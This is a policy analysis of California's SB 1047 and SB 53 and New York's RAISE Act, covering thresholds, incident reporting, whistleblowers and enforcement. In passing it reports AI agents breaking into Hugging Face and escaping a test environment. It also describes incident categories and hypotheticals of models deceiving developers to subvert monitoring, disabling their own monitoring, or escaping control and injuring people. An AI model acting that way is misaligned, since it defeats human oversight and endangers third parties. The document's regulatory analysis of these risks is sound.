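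SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request. It would have let employees and contractors warn the state about a dangerous model even if their company had broken no law. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

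### Who wanted it and who did not

The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote exceeded that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

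Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth". The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the companies OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic concluded after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. From the New World, a newsletter whose author campaigned against the bill, listed Nancy Pelosi, Democrats on the House science committee and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte among its opponents. Hundreds of academics and startup founders signed letters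 against it.

Many of the bill's critics worried about open models. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing such models and leave startups dependent on proprietary ones. The concern had a technical basis, because the bill made the original developer plan for what other people might turn its model into. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could do this reliably. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, starts to change a model's behaviour. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data. Yet responsibility passed to the company doing the fine-tuning only if it used about a third of the compute that brought a model under the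 bill. The final bill required only "reasonable care", but a developer of open models could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored their actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored where a company used a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

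The first half of this objection is well supported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto, concluded that training compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model. Because SB 1047 fixed the cost floor in law, the state could not have extended the bill to a cheap but capable model, such as DeepSeek's R1, even if tests had shown it to be dangerous.

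But the bill used size to decide which developers had to test their models, and used the test results to decide whether a release was legal. Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, thought compute might work best as a first filter. A law that requires precautions before training also cannot base its coverage on tests of "actual risks", because there is not yet a trained model to test. SB 1047 did use size as more than a filter, since a developer above the threshold had to be able to shut its model down and undergo annual audits however harmless the model proved to be.

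The warnings that followed the veto came mostly from large developers. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field, and in May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither company has published its training compute, so this evidence only loosely supports the compute threshold.

The argument about use is weaker for catastrophic harms. Whether a hospital uses a model matters a great deal for the risk of a biased diagnosis, but much less for the risk that someone gets help making a pathogen. The same model that answers a shop's emails can also answer questions about virology.

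A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection to regulating models by size was evidently not decisive. SB 1047's requirements for models above the threshold probably mattered more.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it. He added that the veto left companies with unenforceable voluntary commitments and no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Wiener was surely right about the complaint that the bill was too narrow. If small models are also dangerous, that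 is a reason to widen the law, and the veto left large models uncovered too.

### An expert report built on history

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released its final report on 17 June. It took no position on any particular bill.

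In the report, Bommasani and colleagues argue for early rules on the grounds that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. They observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. For AI, they rely on modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, drawing on three main cases from that history.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the tobacco industry as an example of concealment. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it, but they paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for their trade association warned of melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast warming with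 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The California report concludes that governments need independent checks on what companies say about their own risks. Some commenters objected that AI companies publish safety reports and warnings, roughly the opposite of what tobacco companies did. The report accepts that the motives may differ, but adds that it is too early to know whether AI companies will live up to their declarations.

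The third case, the internet, bears most directly on whether to legislate before a disaster. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security by 1976, but little changed. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself onto 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the early design had by then become hard to change, and that the failure to act sooner still seriously harms the United States.

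This case is less convincing than it looks. The Morris worm spread through weak passwords and flaws in particular programs, including a mail program with a debugging feature left on. Administrators could fix those without redesigning the internet, so the worm is a poor example of a locked-in mistake. Email's design, which lets senders forge their addresses, would have been a better one. The government paid for the early network and could change it by instructing its own contractors, while California has to impose duties on private companies that may resist. The report's cost estimates are also inconsistent. It mentions "millions of dollars" a year, and then consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be more than $250 billion. The history supports the more modest claim that security is expensive to add later, but it does not show that legislators in 1976 would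 have known what to require.

A larger weakness is that all three cases are about acting too late. The report adds brief success stories on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, but American cars were killing tens of thousands of people a year when the federal government required belts in 1968, and the report credits building codes to "significant trial and error". Its closest example of a successful anticipatory rule is a single sentence on biosecurity, where regulation covers research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it. Newsom's experts therefore gave California hardly any evidence of what an early safety law can achieve, though their evidence of the harm delay can do is good.

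### "Trust but verify"

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to use about arms control. The report uses the phrase to mean that the state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own models, make them disclose more of it, and let outsiders check their claims. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

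The recommendations follow from this:

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about how people use them afterwards. Independent researchers should have legal protection when they probe a model for flaws, since many companies' terms of service threaten them with bans.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report harmful events, while users could do so voluntarily. The state should begin with a narrow definition so that trivial reports do not bury the serious ones. Even mandatory schemes suffer from underreporting, as with vaccine reactions.
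- **Whistleblowers.** Protection could extend beyond reports of lawbreaking, because a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Legislators should also consider covering contractors.
- **Thresholds.** Legislators should not rely on compute alone, and should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The authors also warn against sorting developers by ordinary measures of company size, since small firms can build powerful models.

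The report did not revive SB 1047's bar on release or its shutdown requirement. Senator Scott Wiener turned to a new bill, SB 53, which his office described as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

### What later California law kept and dropped

SB 53 kept these parts of SB 1047, several of them in a weaker form:

- the threshold of 10^26 operations;
- a published safety framework;
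- incident reports to the state, with a longer normal deadline;
- whistleblower protection, for a narrower group of workers;
- civil penalties that the attorney general can seek in court;
- the plan for CalCompute.

It dropped the following:

- the $100 million cost test, with a revenue test now deciding who has the heavier duties;
- the bar on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
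- the annual independent audit;
- identity checks on customers of large computing clusters;
- the Board of Frontier Models;
- penalties based on the cost of training, and the attorney general's power to seek punitive damages;
- the required ability to shut a model down, an idea that returned in 2026.

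## California's SB 53

Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. The new law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, its sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode.

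AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel", but it won slightly fewer votes than the original. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the final count as 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. The legislature had passed the stronger bill a year earlier, so the weaker version was needed to get the governor's approval.

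### How the bill grew and then shrank

When Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. In July, after Newsom's experts had published their report, Wiener added safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. The July draft also required large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2030.

The Assembly's amendments of 5 September removed the audit requirement and introduced the revenue test for the heavier duties, although the experts had warned against such tests. According to the law's own findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

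Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments. It said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and that SB 53 would require what it and its main competitors already did. This suggests that Anthropic would have to change little to comply. It would still benefit, because a competitor could no longer stop publishing its safety practices to save time.

OpenAI took the other side. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law granted a small part of this. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles wildfires and earthquakes, may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a company can then follow that rule instead. Signing the EU's Code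 does not exempt anyone. (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047.)

### Who has to do what

Every frontier developer has a short list of duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and large frontier developers have a longer one:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
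|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a model | Publish basic facts about it | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk or its management | Do not mislead about compliance with the framework |
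| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them | Run an anonymous internal channel |

A smaller developer's transparency report at release gives only basic information: the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any restrictions, a website and a way to contact the company. The statute requires risk assessments only from large developers, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as part of every developer's report. Large developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Many already publish a "system card", a long technical document about a model, and can put the required information there.

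The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the company's own governance. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

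SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from models it runs in-house, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its precautions before it uses a model "extensively internally", even if it never releases that model. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. These summaries are confidential. The office can learn about models unknown to the public, but SB 53 gives it no power to test them or stop the developer from using them.

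The ban on false statements also applies to statements outside the documents that the law requires. For example, a company may be in breach if an executive tells a conference that a model cannot help with biological weapons when the company's tests show that it can. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

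The statute lists four kinds of event, and two of them require that somebody has died or been physically hurt:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. Theft alone does not count.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." This probably means harm large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A purely financial disaster could qualify without any injury, although a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.
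- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." One injury is enough.
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Nobody needs to be hurt, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It also does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that fit one of the four descriptions of an incident, so it is not a general duty to warn.

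Suppose thieves copy the weights of a leading model in March, the company finds out that month, and in June someone uses the copy in an attack that injures a hospital patient. California's reporting deadline starts in June, when the company learns of the injury. A signatory to the EU's Code would have had to report the theft within five days of learning about it in March. By June, the state could do much less to prevent the harm. This delay is odd in a law meant to give early warning, and it is hard to see what a company would lose by reporting a theft confidentially.

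OpenAI later asked California to close part of this gap. In August 2026, a month after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it called for amendments to the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget, the company wanted compulsory "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI used "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, whether or not anyone is injured. The proposal is narrow and closely matches what had just happened to OpenAI, but it would require a specific precaution, whereas SB 53 otherwise leaves the choice of precautions almost entirely to the companies.

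### Promises that the state can enforce

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, but it does not set a level of acceptable risk. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, and the attorney general can take the developer to court for it. Before 2026, a company that broke a published safety promise mostly risked embarrassment.

What the law requires therefore differs from company to company. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that can help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous. In its framework, Company A promises that outside experts will spend four weeks attacking the safeguards before any such model goes on sale, but staff stop the tests after three weeks to meet a launch date. Company B promises in its framework to "consider test results and apply appropriate mitigations", and it releases its model with a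 filter that blocks only the most obvious questions. Company A has broken the law and Company B probably has not, even though Company B's model is more dangerous.

B's framework must address all ten subjects, including its capability thresholds. If it skipped one, it would not be the "compliant document" that the statute requires. When B releases the model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and disclose if no outsider took part. It cannot call its safeguards strong if it knows that they are weak. A reader could therefore compare the two frameworks and see that B has promised very little. But the law requires B only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and B could satisfy that with a threshold so high that none of its models will reach it for years.

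Company lawyers may push for vaguer frameworks, because a precise promise now carries much more legal risk than a vague one. The rule on changes adds to the problem, since a developer can apparently drop an inconvenient commitment before a launch and publish the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. It must still explain the change publicly, which it didn't have to do before the law.

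A defender of the law could reply, as with the EU's Code, that nobody had a trustworthy limit to write into it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* treats SB 53 as a first step towards later regulation, and the legislature claimed little more for it. The legislature wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but SB 53 lacks the general duty to take due care that SB 1047 would have imposed.

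### Penalties and who may sue

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its framework. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that could be liable, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as large. The total penalty in California would depend on how a court counts violations, which the statute does not specify.

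Only the attorney general can bring the case. Competitors, advocacy groups and people injured by a model cannot sue under these provisions. The attorney general could have sought injunctions under SB 1047, but SB 53's penalty section does not mention them, so SB 53 offers no obvious way to halt a release.

The penalty section also covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a deadly loss of control breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so. The attorney general might pursue such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The penalties under that law are modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation in its suit against OpenAI.

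Violations of SB 53 are harder to find than to punish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, tips from employees or the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

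### The whistleblower rules

California has no inspectors in the laboratories, so it relies heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve lawbreaking, which matters because a company with a weak framework can legally create a serious danger.

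An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order temporary relief, such as a return to work, while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and normally show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

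These remedies are strong, but few people qualify for them. A covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Earlier drafts also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

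An engineer who maintains the training computers might notice that a model is disabling its own monitoring. If she thinks her employer is violating SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protects her, since it covers any employee who reports lawbreaking. If her employer is following its framework but the framework is inadequate, SB 53 does not protect her, because handling such risks is not her job. It would protect a member of the safety team who made the same report. The legislature followed the experts' advice on dangers that break no law, but only for a small group of people, and it ignored their suggestion about contractors.

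Covered employees may report only to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. They may not report to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, where the companies themselves report incidents. The word "illusion" in Winshell's headline goes too far for the safety teams, who gained real rights, but is about right for most other people who work on frontier models.

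### The Midas Project's allegations

The largest developers published frameworks to comply with the law. Anthropic released its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI relied on its older Preparedness Framework until May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for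 models that had high cyber ability and could also act on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the law let the company both write the rule and be the first to interpret it, after it had already released the model. Courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a safety framework. If ambiguity helped the drafter, companies would have one more reason to write vaguely.

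In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 that year, including one in the release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model for the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, including cyber offence and loss of control, and to place it in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September, but none of the published documents assigned a tier for any of the four risks.

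OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating, "Critical", and readers lost little by not seeing a tier number. The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

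If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, it seems to have left out results that SB 53 requires in the transparency report. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the older framework's ratings amount to the same assessment, though for loss of control it would have to show that such an assessment exists. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier in each release.

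California did not require OpenAI to commit to tiers for loss-of-control risk. Since OpenAI's framework covers the Code's four risks, the company probably wrote one document to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code. If so, commitments made under a voluntary European code became enforceable in a Californian court. This partly addresses the worry about vague frameworks, at least for companies that have signed the Code, because the Code requires measurable tiers.

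The Midas Project found the alleged violations by comparing published documents. Comparing documents could not have revealed that a company had run a test badly or ignored the result. The state still needs an insider or an investigation to discover those failures.

### What officials did in the first year

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named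 the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

Outsiders cannot tell how well incident reporting works, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the law's definitions are also due that month.

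Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, co-wrote the report and has since moved to Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote it, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The report's list of what the law leaves undone is more telling because one would expect people this close to the law to judge it kindly.

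The report identifies several implementation choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to separate important incident reports from trivial ones. The level of detail may matter most, because it determines whether a company's framework is good enough, but SB 53 does not assign that decision to any agency. The only regulations the statute mentions concern federal substitutes for incident reporting. Either the legislature would have to write a standard, or the attorney general would have to establish one by suing a company over a vague framework.

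The Carnegie group also wants California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The injury requirements hinder that reporting. The group's last concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and progress might accelerate sharply. That work would happen inside the companies, possibly long before a release. Under SB 53, the state's only regular information about it would be the companies' own confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments.

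## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 and, much like SB 1047, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but three months later she signed an amendment that replaced nearly all of it with California's wording. Illinois also followed California in July 2026, but added an annual independent audit, which legislators in both California and New York had proposed and then dropped.

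### One act, several texts

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The draft of 3 June, as the New York State Senate printed it, was stricter than anything New York later enacted. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It would have let employees warn the attorney general about a dangerous model even if the company was not breaking the law, and given the same right to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. It would also have required a company about to become a large developer to write a safety protocol before it started training. The next draft, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to 9 June, dropped all these provisions. The bill passed three days later, with a near-unanimous vote in the Senate, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill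 to the governor's desk*.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. She signed the June text, including the release ban, but lawmakers had promised to change it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains this New York custom, known as a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. No rule obliges the legislature to pass those changes, though no legislature has yet broken such an agreement. Hochul has used the method on roughly one bill in seven.

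The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq. It repealed and replaced the entire earlier text. The December text was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law, so on paper the stricter law applied for eight days before the amendment moved the start to 1 January 2027. Companies had little reason to worry, because their lawyers had been working from the expected amendment for months.

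The main provisions changed as follows:

| Provision | Draft of 3 June 2025 | Passed 12 June, signed 19 December 2025 | Amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; any model distilled from one | The same, but distilled models only above $5 million in compute | Above 10^26 operations, at any cost; no separate rule for distilled models |
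| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | The same | More than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
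| Independent audit | Every year | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Published summaries often mix up these texts. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual independent audit among the duties, although the sponsors had removed that requirement six months before Hochul signed the bill. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* sets out to describe the amended law but gives the old threshold of 100 casualties and the phrase "limited human intervention", which comes from the 3 June draft.

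### What the amendment removed and added

The most important loss in the amendments was the power to stop a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul signed it in December, prohibited a large developer from "deploying" a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model for anything except developing it, testing it or complying with the law. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such ban, does not mention injunctions, and defines "deploy" as only making a model available to somebody else.

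The amendment also narrowed what a company must report. The December text covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of important safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. A company had to report any of these that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amendment replaced them with the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53, so a theft now counts only if it leads to death or injury.

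This makes New York's short deadline much less useful. Companies have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California. Suppose again that thieves copy a model's weights in March and nobody is hurt until June. Under the December text, the 72 hours would probably have started in March. Under the amended text, they start in June, so New York learns of the theft about three months later than it could have, but still twelve days sooner than California would.

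The change in coverage matters most for well-funded companies with little revenue. For example, a start-up that has raised $2 billion and spent $300 million training a single model, but has nothing on sale, would have been a large developer with all the duties under the December text. The amended text does not require it to have a safety framework, and the penalties do not apply to it.

Some changes made the law broader. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and the list of dangers now includes cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Because the cost test was removed, models will not gradually drop out of the law as computing gets cheaper. Smaller frontier developers, which the December text did not cover, now have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models. The amendment also added reports on internal use, a register of developers and an office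 to run the system. In some respects New York will learn more about the companies than it would have under the December text, but it gave up its means of stopping them.

### The pressure on Hochul and Bores

Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025) presents the signing as a victory over what Gounardes's office called "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." Calling it a victory was generous, given the changes Gounardes had already agreed to.

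In November 2025, while Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan and Hochul was still deciding on the bill, a political committee called Leading the Future announced that it would spend heavily to defeat him. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign came too late to affect the legislature's vote, and it is unclear whether it influenced Hochul. It probably made more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere who were considering sponsoring similar bills.

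Hochul gave consistency as her reason, saying that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier, and matching rules in two states are harder to portray as a patchwork.

Consistency with California is a good argument for common definitions, which let a company write one framework for both states. It does little to justify the smaller fines, because they still don't match California's. A repeat violation can cost $3 million in New York and $1 million in California. Keeping the release ban would not have forced any company to write a second framework either. Industry pressure seems a more likely reason for reducing the fines and dropping the ban.

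### What companies must do from January 2027

The safety framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, and Mondaq describes the wording as the same. However, California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This small difference could matter, because a company with a vague framework may satisfy California but would find it harder to argue that it had described anything in detail.

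Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company can follow a different schedule only if the state agrees, whereas in California the company chooses its own. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. The summaries are confidential, as they are in California.

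A company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe so, and it cannot wait until it has finished investigating. As in California, it has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the report to the state. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that it has lost control of a model that is still running and has disabled a hospital's network and injured a patient. The developer must warn the authorities by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and file its report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

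The RAISE Act requires registration, which California's law does not. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the system's running costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

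Under the strongest language left in the Act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The Act gives the state no grounds for refusing a statement that contains the required information, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's identical copy of the amendment. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company it could apply to.

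The RAISE Act sets larger penalties than California's law for the same violations, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can sue.

Because these duties begin on 1 January 2027, there was no compliance record to judge by in early December 2026.

### The office that runs it

New York has a specialised office for frontier AI, which California lacks. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries and can pass them to the attorney general or other agencies. From January 2028, it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

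DIGIT can also write rules, which is probably the most useful power the amendment created. It could define "in detail" by regulation, while California has no agency that could do so. It may also require further reports, such as an account of what a company did after an incident. But it can only make rules that carry out the Act or add reporting and publication requirements, so it probably could not set a limit on acceptable risk or forbid a release. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul was considering requiring "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. Such a requirement would probably need another statute.

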